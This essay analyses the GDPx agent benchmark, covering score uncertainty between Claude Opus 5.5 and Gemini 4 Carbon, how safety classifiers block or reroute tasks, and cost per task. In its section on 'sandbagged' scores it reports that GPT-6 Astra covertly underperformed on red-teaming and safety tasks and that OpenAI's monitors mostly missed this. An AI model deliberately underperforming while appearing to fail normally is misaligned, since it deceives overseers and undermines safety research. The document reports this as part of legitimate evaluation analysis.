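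If each task is graded pass or fail and a model's repeated attempts at a task always agree, the gap depends only on the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. Suppose Opus 5.5 solved 25 of 209 equally weighted tasks and Carbon solved 23, which would give scores close to the real ones. The standard error of the gap would then be roughly √d / 209, where d is the number of tasks that only one model solved.

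| Tasks both solved | Only Opus 5.5 solved | Only Carbon solved | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 20 | 3.1 points |
| 15 | 10 | 8 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 points |

Chance alone would produce about three shared tasks, so the first row matches the estimate for separate task sets. The error shrinks as the models share more tasks, but it stays above 1.1 points in all three rows.

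Even if Opus 5.5 solved every task that Carbon solved, the models would differ on only two tasks, both solved by Opus 5.5 alone. Two tosses of a fair coin give the same result half the time, so this would be very weak evidence that one model is better.

The real overlap is probably smaller, because each model beat the other in several domains. Kan and colleagues describe all the leading models as "spiky", meaning much stronger in some domains than in others.

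The launch result still slightly favours Opus 5.5. Based only on the scores and the standard errors in the table above, Opus 5.5 has roughly a 65% to 80% chance of also winning on a very large set of similar tasks. Results from elsewhere don't change this estimate much, since Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its general index and Opus 5.5 first on coding agents.

Rerunning the benchmark on the same 206 tasks would remove the luck in choosing tasks, but results could still vary between attempts at the same task. If repeated attempts partly agree, as in the middle row of the earlier table, variation between attempts alone gives the gap a standard error of about 1.3 points. A second run would then put Carbon first about one time in four.

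SemiAnalysis has the grade for every attempt, so it could replace these estimates with a proper calculation. It could draw tasks at random from each partner's set, with repeats allowed, then recalculate the gap, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results would show how much the gap depends on particular tasks, and the method would account for partial credit and unequal domain sizes.

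None of this covers errors that systematically affect one model, such as a lower effort setting or a harness that suits it badly. More tasks and attempts would not remove these errors.

### Uncertainty within a domain

The results for single domains are much less precise than the overall scores. For a model that solves 20% of a domain's 15 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points if attempts at the same task always agree and 6 points if they are independent.

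Carbon's narrow win in software engineering is very weak evidence of which model is the better programmer. The domain has 15 tasks, each scored pass or fail, so solving one task on all three attempts is worth 6.7 points, and a single task could easily have decided the order.

The evidence for Opus 5.5's win in chip design is probably stronger. Three partners supplied the 45 tasks, and the standard error would be about 6 points even if repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result. Its wins in hardware design and quant trading are each based on one partner's tasks, and how much confidence they deserve depends on the margins.

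However, the differences between domains are unlikely to be pure luck. Kan and colleagues found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses. Random errors would not usually produce the same pattern in several related models, although shared safety filters could.

### SemiAnalysis' reading of the results

Kan and colleagues call Opus 5.5 the best all-round model. This fairly describes the launch results, in which it had the highest average and won three domains, more than they credit to any other model. Given the size of the likely error, it is less certain that Opus 5.5 is the best all-round model.

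A high average doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 did well in every domain, which "all-round" could also suggest. A model that scored 40% in three domains and 1.5% in the other eight would average 12.0%. Opus 5.5 was behind both Gemini models in cybersecurity, according to TecStudio, and behind Astra in two other domains.

They also write that Carbon is the only model "in the same ballpark as Opus and Astra". Carbon belongs in this group, since its launch score was between the other two, but the launch scores don't support "only". Muse Wonder Full was 0.6 points behind Astra, and Fable 5.1, GPT 6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 were all within 1.4 points of it. Astra was 2.4 points behind Opus 5.5, so a group that includes both should also include several more models.

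Kan and colleagues may have meant that Carbon was the only model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI to come close. Their remark was about a second ranking, which excludes the three domains affected by safety filters. On the main leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder Full is still an exception, though it was closer to Astra than to Opus 5.5.

Their description of Carbon as a real improvement for Google has better support. Carbon scored 3.6 points more than Argon, an increase of about 50% and more than three times the gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5. If the two Gemini models tend to solve the same tasks, as related models often do, the standard error of the 3.6-point difference may be well under 2 points. Artificial Analysis also found large gains over Argon, including 293 Elo points for the presentation of office work and 120 for the quality of its analysis.

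## Safety classifiers and the ranking without three domains

Kan and colleagues' launch article includes a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three domains in which safety filters sometimes stop a model from doing a task. GPT-6 Astra comes first in this ranking, and Carbon falls behind Astra and two other models that it beats on the main leaderboard.

### How a filter interrupts an agent

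A safety classifier is a program, separate from the model, that checks the text going into and out of the model. It blocks the exchange if it classifies the text as dangerous. The difficult cases are mostly dual-use requests, where the same knowledge could help a defender or an attacker.

A safety classifier can block a long agent run at many points. The harness resends the history at every step, so an alarming passage in an early file stays in the input, and any new command could also trigger the classifier. If the chance of a block were 1% per step, an 80-step run would have a 55% chance of at least one block.

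When a safety classifier blocks a request, the run may end or an older model may take over. Anthropic reroutes many cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, according to the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*. If this rerouting happened on GDPx, some of the work credited to Opus 5.5 came from a weaker model.

A model can also be trained to refuse certain requests itself. A company can loosen a classifier for customers it trusts without changing the model, but a trained refusal is part of the model. Companies can also rely more on one and less on the other. Kan and colleagues later found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but that the new model itself refuses tasks the old classifiers blocked.

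Most of Opus 5.5's blocks on GDPx probably came from classifiers. Anthropic's system card describes a test of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often.

SemiAnalysis keeps blocked attempts in the average. Under binary grading, an attempt that ends in a block scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under continuous grading, it could get some credit for work done before the block. A run that stops early also uses fewer tokens, which lowers the model's average cost per task.

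### What SemiAnalysis means by "sandbagged"

Kan and colleagues write that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have "sandbagged" overall scores, meaning that the models' safety classifiers lowered them. In AI safety research, sandbagging usually means that a model deliberately performs worse than it can, and SemiAnalysis does not claim that either model did this.

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI found Astra quietly underperforming on safety research such as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. GDPx's alignment tasks are also safety research, so this behavior, as well as Astra's filters, could have lowered its score there. Covert underperformance is harder to detect than a block by a filter because the run looks like an ordinary failure.

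### The order without the three domains

HelenTech reports that Astra is first in the ranking without the three domains, and that GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are above Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon is eighth, as it is on the main leaderboard. Neither HelenTech nor the text of the launch article gives Opus 5.5's place or any model's score in this ranking, but the main leaderboard scores limit what these could be.

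A model's overall score is the average of its 11 domain scores, so its average over the eight remaining domains can be at most 11/8 of its overall score. It would reach that maximum only if it scored zero in the three missing domains. Astra's maximum is 13.2%, and every other model must be below Astra. The table applies the same reasoning to the other models, assuming that SemiAnalysis kept the same grades and weighted the eight remaining domains equally.

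| Model | Main score | Place without the three domains | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | first | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | probably second | 13.2% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 8.4% | above Carbon | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.2% | above Carbon | 11.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | below Astra, Sol and Sonnet 5.5 | 11.3% |

Opus 5.5's second place is an inference from two sources. Kan and colleagues name Opus and Astra together as the standard that Carbon approaches, and HelenTech reports that Sol and Sonnet 5.5 passed Carbon but does not say that they passed Opus.

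Opus 5.5 almost certainly stays ahead of Carbon without biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Its average lead of 1.1 points across all 11 domains adds up to about 12 points. Carbon scored higher in biology and cybersecurity, so removing those two increases Opus 5.5's lead. Removing alignment could put Carbon ahead only if Opus 5.5 won that domain by more than 12 points plus Carbon's combined lead in the other two. If the models tied in alignment, Opus 5.5's average lead would grow to at least 1.5 points.

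The change in first place also shows that the filters did not completely block Opus 5.5 in the three domains. Its main leaderboard scores add up to about 26 points more than Astra's. Astra leads once cybersecurity, biology and alignment are removed, so Opus 5.5 must have outscored it by more than that margin in those domains combined, which means Opus 5.5 averaged at least about 9% in them. Astra did far worse there because its filters blocked more, it was weaker at the tasks, or both.

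By the same calculation, Carbon scored about 30 points more than Sonnet 5.5 across the three domains, perhaps more. Filters may explain some of that gap. Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to ship with cybersecurity safeguards, according to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*).

### What Anthropic and Google have disclosed about their filters

Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block some legitimate work. Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards enforce the same policy as Opus 5's, but the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), so they block more borderline text. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives, where a classifier blocks something it wasn't meant to.

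The policy still allows some security work. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, lets any customer search source code for vulnerabilities. If Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5's policy here too, its classifiers could allow a GDPx task that involves finding a flaw in code but might block one that involves exploiting it.

In biology, Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had relaxed in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. How much the safeguards lowered Opus 5.5's GDPx score therefore depends on how many of the biology tasks, all from the partner LatchBio, involve such subjects.

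Google has filters too. Franzen reports that Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders a cybersecurity version of Carbon with fewer guardrails than the ordinary version. We can't infer from this how the two companies' biology filters compare.

It is also unclear which version of Carbon SemiAnalysis tested, since GDPx came out before the model's public release. If SemiAnalysis used the less restricted version, Carbon's cybersecurity score would overstate what an ordinary customer can get. On 26 November, after the public release, the leaderboard still listed Carbon at 10.9%, but SemiAnalysis may have kept the original result.

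### Blocked or unable: cybersecurity

TecStudio reports that both Gemini models beat the OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity on GDPx, and that Meta's Muse models beat all of these. Tests without filters make it unlikely that the OpenAI and Anthropic models lacked cybersecurity skill.

With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test from the company Irregular. 三村 gives scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5 on the same test, and warns readers to distinguish the model's ability from what ordinary users can access.

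The evidence for Astra is even stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had disabled their safeguards and cautions that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on. Given these results, lack of skill probably doesn't explain why Astra trailed both Gemini models on GDPx.

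Neither test included Carbon, so the tests can't show which model would score highest in cybersecurity without filters. GDPx's tasks may also require different skills than breaking into a network does. Still, the results make blocking the most likely reason that Astra and Opus 5.5 scored low in this domain.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. SemiAnalysis' main ranking is unusual because it includes the filters' effects, but this brings it closer to what customers experience.

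### Blocked or unable: biology

The evidence that blocking explains Carbon's win in biology is weaker. SemiAnalysis later gave the same explanation when another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, took the lead in biology. Google's models could be winning because OpenAI and Anthropic block more, but they could also be better at biology.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, where Carbon came first, Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% and Astra 64.6%, according to the comparison Anthropic published with Opus 5.5. Astra is also heavily filtered, so Opus 5.5's filters can't easily explain the gap between them, unless they blocked more of the test than Astra's did.

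SemiAnalysis could learn more by counting the blocked attempts. Suppose biology has 15 tasks with three attempts each, graded pass or fail. Carbon passes 9 of its 45 attempts and scores 20%. Opus 5.5 passes 5 and scores 11%, but a filter blocks 20 of its attempts, so it passes 5 of the 25 it can finish, which is also 20%. The two models might be equally good, although the blocked tasks could be harder or easier than the rest.

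Safety classifiers can trigger at different rates even in models from the same company. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Knowing that a model has safety classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how much they lowered its score.

Anthropic's top models allow a cleaner experiment because the company releases the same model in two forms. Fable has strict safeguards, and Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* states that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Running both forms on GDPx's biology tasks would show how much the safeguards lower the score, since the two differ only in their safeguards.

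### Which ranking is right

The case for the main ranking is that buyers can't use an ability the seller blocks. A security firm that pays for Opus 5.5 but gets Opus 4.8's work, or none, has a worse product, regardless of what the underlying model could have done. Kan and colleagues think buyers underrate this, and for that reason recommend Muse Wonder Full as the best available cybersecurity model.

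The argument for the ranking without the three domains is that a test of ability shouldn't penalize caution. A filter reflects a company's decision about risk, so a blocked answer doesn't show that the model couldn't have answered correctly. Kan and colleagues accept both arguments in their November article and write that either leaderboard could be called the "correct" one.

For most buyers, the main ranking is more useful than the one without three domains, and the result in their own domain is more useful still. Neither ranking shows how the models would compare for customers with special access. Fairwind members can use a less restricted Carbon, and Anthropic planned to extend its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the filters for approved customers, to Opus 5.5.

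The second ranking is also a weaker measure of ability than it first appears. It drops biology altogether, so it leaves out any skill Carbon has there and doesn't show what Opus 5.5 or Astra could do with the filters off. With three domains removed, the near-zero results in finance and law make up a quarter of the score instead of 18%. If each partner supplied 15 tasks, one software engineering task would be worth 0.83 points instead of 0.61, so luck would matter more.

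The ranking without the three domains may still include tasks affected by filters. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM*, reports that Opus 5.5 automatically switches to the less capable Opus 5 when someone asks for help with developing language models. Such requests could well come up in the recursive self-improvement domain. The second ranking keeps that domain, and Astra won it by a clear margin. Some of Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 in that ranking may therefore come from Anthropic's restrictions.

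In November, SemiAnalysis changed the method and also switched the second ranking to partial grading to get more information from finance and law. A model's rank can therefore differ between the two versions of that ranking because of the grading as well as its rivals.

Both rankings count a justified block, a mistaken block and a failed attempt the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that separates some of these. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would come first. GDPx gives no credit for a correct refusal, so a company could raise its model's score by removing the safety filters.

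A change to the safety filters can also change a score while the model stays the same. If Anthropic relaxed Opus 5.5's biology filters as it did with Fable 5's, and the model gained 12 points in that domain, its overall score would rise by 1.1 points, which equals its launch lead over Carbon. SemiAnalysis could make such changes visible by publishing the share of blocked attempts next to each domain score.

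## How SemiAnalysis reports cost per task

SemiAnalysis publishes each model's average cost per task alongside its score. At launch, Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task, Carbon just over $16 and GPT-6 Astra about $54, according to HelenTech. TecStudio gives the same figures, but both outlets relied on a 2 November article by the news site 9to5Google, so they are not independent sources. Carbon scored about nine tenths as high as Opus 5.5 and cost a little under a third as much.

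SemiAnalysis had argued for comparing models by cost per task rather than cost per token before it released GDPx. It called cost per task the "true north star metric" shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Its example was Anthropic's Mythos, which cost about five times as much per token as Opus but offset much of the difference by using fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

Astra is a similar case. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times Opus 5.5's, yet Astra's average bill on GDPx was only about 6% higher. If SemiAnalysis paid list prices, Astra's tokens would have cost at most $22 at Opus 5.5's rates, so Astra used less than half as many tokens as Opus 5.5, weighted by price. Blocks by safety filters may explain part of the difference in token use.

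### The cost chart

On the GDPx site, Kan and colleagues plot each model's score against its average cost per task, on an axis marked from $1 to $50. Readers can switch the cost axis to output tokens. They can also view the results for a single domain, which are more useful to a buyer than the overall average.

The cost axis is logarithmic, so the step from $1 to $2 is as wide as the step from $25 to $50. This keeps the cheap models from bunching together at the left edge, but it makes large dollar differences look smaller. The gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 takes up about 30% of the distance from $1 to $50, whereas on a linear axis it would take up about 70%.

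Output token counts don't depend on prices or discounts, so they help show whether a model is cheap because it writes less or because its maker charges less. But they leave out input tokens, which accounted for about half the bill in the illustrative run at Opus 5.5's prices. Differences between tokenizers also make counts hard to compare across companies' models.

The chart omits one of the 20 models, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which had no public price. Kan and colleagues recommend that model for cybersecurity, so buyers in that field can't compare its cost with the other models' costs.

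### The Pareto frontier at launch

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no cheaper model scores as high or higher, so a buyer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose a model off the frontier. Six models were on it at launch.

| Model | Company | GDPx score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% | about $51 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% | just over $16 |
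| GPT 6.1 Terra | OpenAI | probably 8.4% or 8.5% | less than Carbon |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4% | less than Carbon |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% | less than Sol |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1% | less than DeepSeek 4.1 Flash |

The last four costs follow from the definition of the frontier, since a model with a lower score can be on it only if it is cheaper. Terra's score is an estimate. The site's default ranking covers 13 of the 20 models, not including Terra, but the chart's labels appear to be in order of score, with Terra between Fable 5.1 and Sol. If the labels are in that order, Terra was also among the eight best models at launch.

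Astra was not on the frontier because Carbon scored 1.3 points higher for less than a third of the cost. Gemini 4 Argon cost slightly less than Carbon but was not on the frontier either, so Terra or Sol must have scored higher for less money. These results apply only to GDPx and to the models on sale at the time. In September, Artificial Analysis had placed Astra at the front of its cost comparison for coding agents.

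In their launch article, Kan and colleagues write that Luna and DeepSeek compete at the low end, OpenAI leads in the middle and Opus leads at the high end, and that Carbon is worth watching closely. Opus 5.5's place on the frontier is weak evidence that it is good value, because the model with the highest score is always on the frontier, even if it costs $500 per task.

The frontier is also drawn as if the scores were exact. If Carbon is really as good as Opus 5.5 on this kind of work, which the launch scores don't rule out, then Opus 5.5 doesn't belong on the frontier. Carbon's position is safer, because a model would have to match its score for $16 or less to displace it, and the next best score was 1.3 points lower.

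### What the average covers

The chart labels the figure "avg cost per task", but neither the chart nor the free part of the launch article defines it. The simplest reading is that SemiAnalysis averaged the model bill over all attempts, successful or not. On that reading, the whole benchmark, with three attempts at each of 206 tasks, would have cost about $31,500 for Opus 5.5 and $9,900 for Carbon.

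Alternatively, the figure could be the total for all three attempts at a task. One attempt would then cost about $17 with Opus 5.5 and a little over $5 with Carbon. The ratio between the two models' costs would be the same, but the costs per success calculated below would be a third as large.

The average costs almost certainly include failed attempts, since nearly every model would otherwise have no cost figure for finance and law. Most of the money therefore went on attempts that failed or earned only partial credit, and the $51 average is a poor guide to what a successful Opus 5.5 attempt costs. If 12% of attempts succeed, for example, the average success would cost $29 if the average failure cost $54, but $95 if the average failure cost $45.

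A few very long runs could also raise the average. If one Opus 5.5 run in 20 cost $600, those runs would contribute $30 of the $51 average, and the other runs would cost about $22 each. A buyer planning a budget would also want to know the median.

If safety filters stopped 10% of Opus 5.5's attempts almost immediately, the rest would have cost nearly $57 each. If the filters stopped a smaller share of Carbon's attempts, as Kan and colleagues suspect for biology, the cost gap for completed runs may be larger than the published gap. When an older Claude model takes over from Opus 5.5, the cost also depends on the older model's prices.

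Caching could matter even more. It cut the cost of the illustrative run from $88 to $12.50, so a harness that cached well for one model and badly for the other would distort the comparison. SemiAnalysis' chart has no information about caching or about whether Carbon's $16 reflects Google's temporary half price.

It is also unclear whether the average gives equal weight to each task or to each domain. Suppose every partner supplied 15 tasks, and a chip design task costs $100 and any other task costs $37. Chip design has three partners, so it makes up 45 of the 210 tasks. The average cost is then $50.50 if each task counts equally and about $42.70 if each of the 11 domains does. If SemiAnalysis weights costs by task and scores by domain, the cost and score on the chart are based on slightly different mixtures of work.

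Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, mentions critics' objection that test conditions differed between models. It gives no details, but different time limits or effort settings would change costs as well as scores.

### Cost per point and cost per success

Dividing cost by score gives $4.25 per percentage point for Opus 5.5 and $1.47 for Carbon. Astra's figure is $5.63.

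A cost per success would mean more to a buyer. The cloud services company DoiT calculates it as

expected cost per solved task = cost per attempt / probability of success.

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts by each model, treating the GDPx scores as if they were success rates.

| | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 attempts | $51,000 | $16,000 | $35,000 |
| Successes | 120 | 109 | 11 |
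| Cost per success | $425 | $147 | about $3,200 per extra success |

The $3,200 is the extra $35,000 divided by the 11 extra successes, or $35 / 0.011 using per-task figures. For a buyer who makes one attempt per task, Opus 5.5 is the better choice only if a success is worth more than $3,200. Carbon is the better choice if a success is worth between $147 and $3,200, and below $147 neither model is worth its cost.

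GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average. At $100 an hour, a success on such a task would save $700, which favours Carbon. Finding a flaw in a chip before manufacture could be worth far more than $3,200, and Opus 5.5 also won the chip design domain.

These figures are rough because GDPx scores include partial credit. If a quarter of Carbon's score came from unfinished tasks, its cost per finished task would be about $196 instead of $147.

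The averages also include tasks that no model can do. A buyer who knows that the models fail at this kind of finance and legal work won't pay for those attempts. If attempts cost the same in every domain and both models scored zero in finance and legal, leaving those domains out would reduce the cost per success to about $348 for Opus 5.5 and $120 for Carbon. A buyer also can't expect one success for every $147 spent on a particular task, because if Carbon can't do that task, further attempts will fail too.

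The $3,200 figure is the least reliable because it depends on the 1.1-point gap, which is smaller than its likely error. An extra success would cost about $1,200 if the true gap were 3 points, and $7,000 if it were half a point. If Carbon is the better model, the additional $35 buys fewer successes.

### What a model bill leaves out

Besides the model bill, a company pays for the agent's computers and professional software, and for people to write the instructions and check the results. GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) includes some of these costs in its analysis of what tasks would cost with models working under human oversight.

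Checking results on work as hard as GDPx's could easily cost more than running the model, because most results are wrong or incomplete and someone has to find out which. The table adds the cost of checking each attempt to the cost of running the model, and again treats scores as success rates.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Opus 5.5, cost per success | Carbon, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $425 | $147 |
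| $100 | $1,258 | $1,064 |
| $330 | about $3,175 | about $3,175 |
| $500 | $4,592 | $4,734 |

If no one checks the results, a success costs almost three times as much with Opus 5.5 as with Carbon. If an expert spends an hour checking each result at $100 an hour, the difference shrinks to 18%. If checking costs more than about $330 per result, Opus 5.5 costs less per success, because its slightly higher score means fewer failures to check. This again assumes that the 1.1-point gap in scores is real.

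Checking can also cancel the savings. On the $700 task, Carbon saves an average of $76 per attempt and costs $16, for a net gain of $60. An hour of checking turns that gain into a $40 loss. For Opus 5.5, it turns a $33 gain into a $67 loss.

DoiT adds the cost of cleaning up after wrong results that pass the checks. This could be by far the largest cost, for example if a company manufactures a chip with a flaw that its engineers missed.

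The output of newer models still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Three Carbon attempts for the price of one

Three Carbon attempts cost about $48, slightly less than one Opus 5.5 attempt. How much the extra attempts help depends on how often Carbon gets the same result when it repeats a task.

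| Carbon's attempts at the same task | Chance that at least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|
| Always agree | 10.9% |
| Partly agree (correlation 0.5) | about 19% |
| Independent | about 29% |

The middle figure assumes that Carbon's chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a common way to model such differences. Calculated the same way, one Opus 5.5 attempt has a 12.0% chance of success, so three Carbon attempts would do better unless they nearly always succeed or fail together. SemiAnalysis' own data on repeated attempts could show how much the extra ones help.

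The buyer also has to recognise the successful attempt. Picking one of the three results at random gives the same 10.9% chance of success as a single attempt, at three times the cost. Paying an expert to check all three may not be worthwhile either. At $100 per check, three Carbon attempts cost $348 including the checks, compared with $151 for one Opus 5.5 attempt. That is 2.3 times the cost for about 1.6 times the chance of success, if Carbon's attempts partly agree.

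Repeated attempts therefore make most sense when software can check the results cheaply and accurately. But when most results are wrong, even a good check accepts many wrong ones. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 single Carbon attempts, it would accept 109 correct results and 89 wrong ones.

Some domains have better checks available than others. In cybersecurity, a program can often confirm that an attack works by running it. Software tests are less conclusive, as the SWE-CoWork results showed. For a contract there may be no automatic check, so a lawyer would have to read all three drafts.

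## 10 November to 1 December 2026: Carbon's discount and the sources of the cost gap

Google released Carbon for general sale to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Carbon was half its standard price until the end of the month, so each token cost half as much as on Opus 5.5. The two models' prices became equal on 1 December. SemiAnalysis had published its GDPx figures nine days before the general release, and Carbon's $16 per task may or may not include the discount.

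### The introductory price and its end

Google Cloud lists these prices for Carbon:

| Price per million tokens | Until 30 November | From 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2 | $4 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output | $10 | $20 |

Carbon's introductory and later prices were both public when GDPx came out. In the 28 October announcement, Kavukcuoglu gave the introductory price as $2 and $10 and put the later price of $4 and $20 in a footnote, without saying when it would take effect. Google had set the date by the general release, although EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) points out that the company gave no hour or time zone.

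*Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rise took effect on schedule and covered every service tier. Customers can still pay $2 and $10 on the batch and flex tiers if they accept slower or lower-priority processing, while priority service now costs $7.20 and $36. Batch processing is a poor fit for agents because they need the result of each step before starting the next.

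Franzen's headline on 10 November said that Carbon "undercuts" Opus 5.5 on price. That was true for three weeks.

Google gave the discount as credits worth 50% of a customer's net spending. The discount excluded a version called Carbon Cyber Permissive, which always costs $4 and $20. This is presumably the version with fewer guardrails that vetted cyber defenders can use.

### Which price is behind the $16

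Neither the GDPx site nor the free parts of SemiAnalysis' two articles give the price used for Carbon. Kan and colleagues leave Muse Wonder Full off the cost chart because it has no public price, which suggests that they multiply each model's token count by its published prices. Carbon had two published prices, and the half price was current and more prominent.

But SemiAnalysis could also have used the standard price. It may have preferred a figure that would still hold after the discount ended, as Artificial Analysis did. If it used its own bills, it may have read them before Google deducted its credits. If it got early access to the Cyber Permissive version, it had no discount.

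If the $16 includes the discount, Carbon would cost about $32 per task at standard prices, and its cost would rise from 0.31 to 0.63 times that of Opus 5.5. Of the $35 gap between the models, $16 would come from the discount and $19 from token use. Opus 5.5 would have used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Carbon, weighted by price.

If SemiAnalysis used standard prices, nearly all of the cost gap comes from token use, with Opus 5.5 using about 3.2 times as many tokens as Carbon. Carbon would also have cost about $8 per task in November, even less than the chart showed.

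Either difference in token use is plausible for long agent runs. The illustrative run on Opus 5.5 had 80 steps and cost $12.50. With steps of the same size and at the same standard prices, Carbon's run would cost 63% as much if it finished in 58 steps, and 31% as much if it finished in about 33. Cost falls faster than the number of steps because the model rereads less history in a shorter run.

Carbon may have taken fewer steps because it worked more directly or because it gave up sooner. Most attempts on GDPx fail, so a model that quickly abandons tasks it can't do saves a lot of money and loses few points. Carbon may also have written less at each step, and the two companies' tokenizers may split the same files into different numbers of tokens. SemiAnalysis could separate some of these causes by publishing the average costs of successful and failed attempts.

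The GDPx site can plot output tokens instead of cost, which allows a rough check on whether the $16 includes the discount. It probably does if Carbon produced around 60% as many output tokens as Opus 5.5, while a figure around 30% would suggest standard prices.

### What a buyer pays from December

With the discount over, Carbon costs either $16 or $32 per attempt at a GDPx task, depending on which price SemiAnalysis used. The table shows how much this matters, again using GDPx scores as success rates.

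| | Carbon costs $16 | Carbon costs $32 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon's cost relative to Opus 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Carbon's cost per success | $147 | $294 |
| Cost of each extra success with Opus 5.5 | about $3,200 | about $1,700 |
| Checking cost per result above which Opus 5.5 is cheaper per success | about $330 | about $160 |
| Carbon attempts for the price of one Opus 5.5 attempt | 3.2 | 1.6 |

At $32, Carbon still costs less per success than Opus 5.5's $425 if nobody checks the results. It also stays on the launch Pareto frontier, because no cheaper model scored as high. But the case for it is much weaker, because paying an expert $100 an hour to check each result for an hour and a half would nearly eliminate its cost advantage. A buyer could also no longer run it three times for the price of one Opus 5.5 attempt.

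For a task worth $700, Carbon's expected gain per attempt falls from $60 to $44, before any checking, compared with $33 for Opus 5.5. Carbon's is still higher, but a slightly larger true gap in scores would now reverse the order.

### Artificial Analysis's costs at standard prices

Artificial Analysis measured both models on its Intelligence Index in October and used standard prices throughout. The half-price row in the table is a recalculation.

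| Per task on the Intelligence Index | Carbon (high effort) | Opus 5.5 (max effort) | Carbon relative to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at standard prices | $7.76 | $10.04 | 0.77 |
| Cost with Carbon at half price | $3.88 | $10.04 | 0.39 |
| Output tokens | 123,000 | 173,000 | 0.71 |

At $20 per million, output tokens cost $2.46 for Carbon and $3.46 for Opus 5.5, about a third of each bill. They account for $1.00 of the $2.28 difference between the models. The other $1.28 must come mostly from input, so Carbon also used fewer input tokens or made better use of the cache.

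The GDPx ratio of 0.31 is much closer to 0.39 than to 0.77, which suggests that SemiAnalysis used the half price. If so, the results of the two tests are roughly consistent, with Carbon using somewhat fewer tokens than Opus 5.5.

The comparison can't settle the matter, because relative costs evidently change a good deal from one test to the other. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost $6.25 per task at max effort, 38% less than Opus 5.5. On GDPx, Astra cost about 6% more than Opus 5.5, a reversal that Google's discount can't explain.

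The next table shows how many times more each model cost on GDPx than on the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Intelligence Index task | GDPx task | GDPx cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $6.25 | about $54 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.04 | about $51 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if $16 is the half price | $7.76 | about $32 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if $16 is the standard price | $7.76 | about $16 | 2.1 |

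A multiple of 4.1 would put Carbon fairly near Opus 5.5, while 2.1 would make it an outlier. This again favours the half price, but two other models are too few to establish a normal range.

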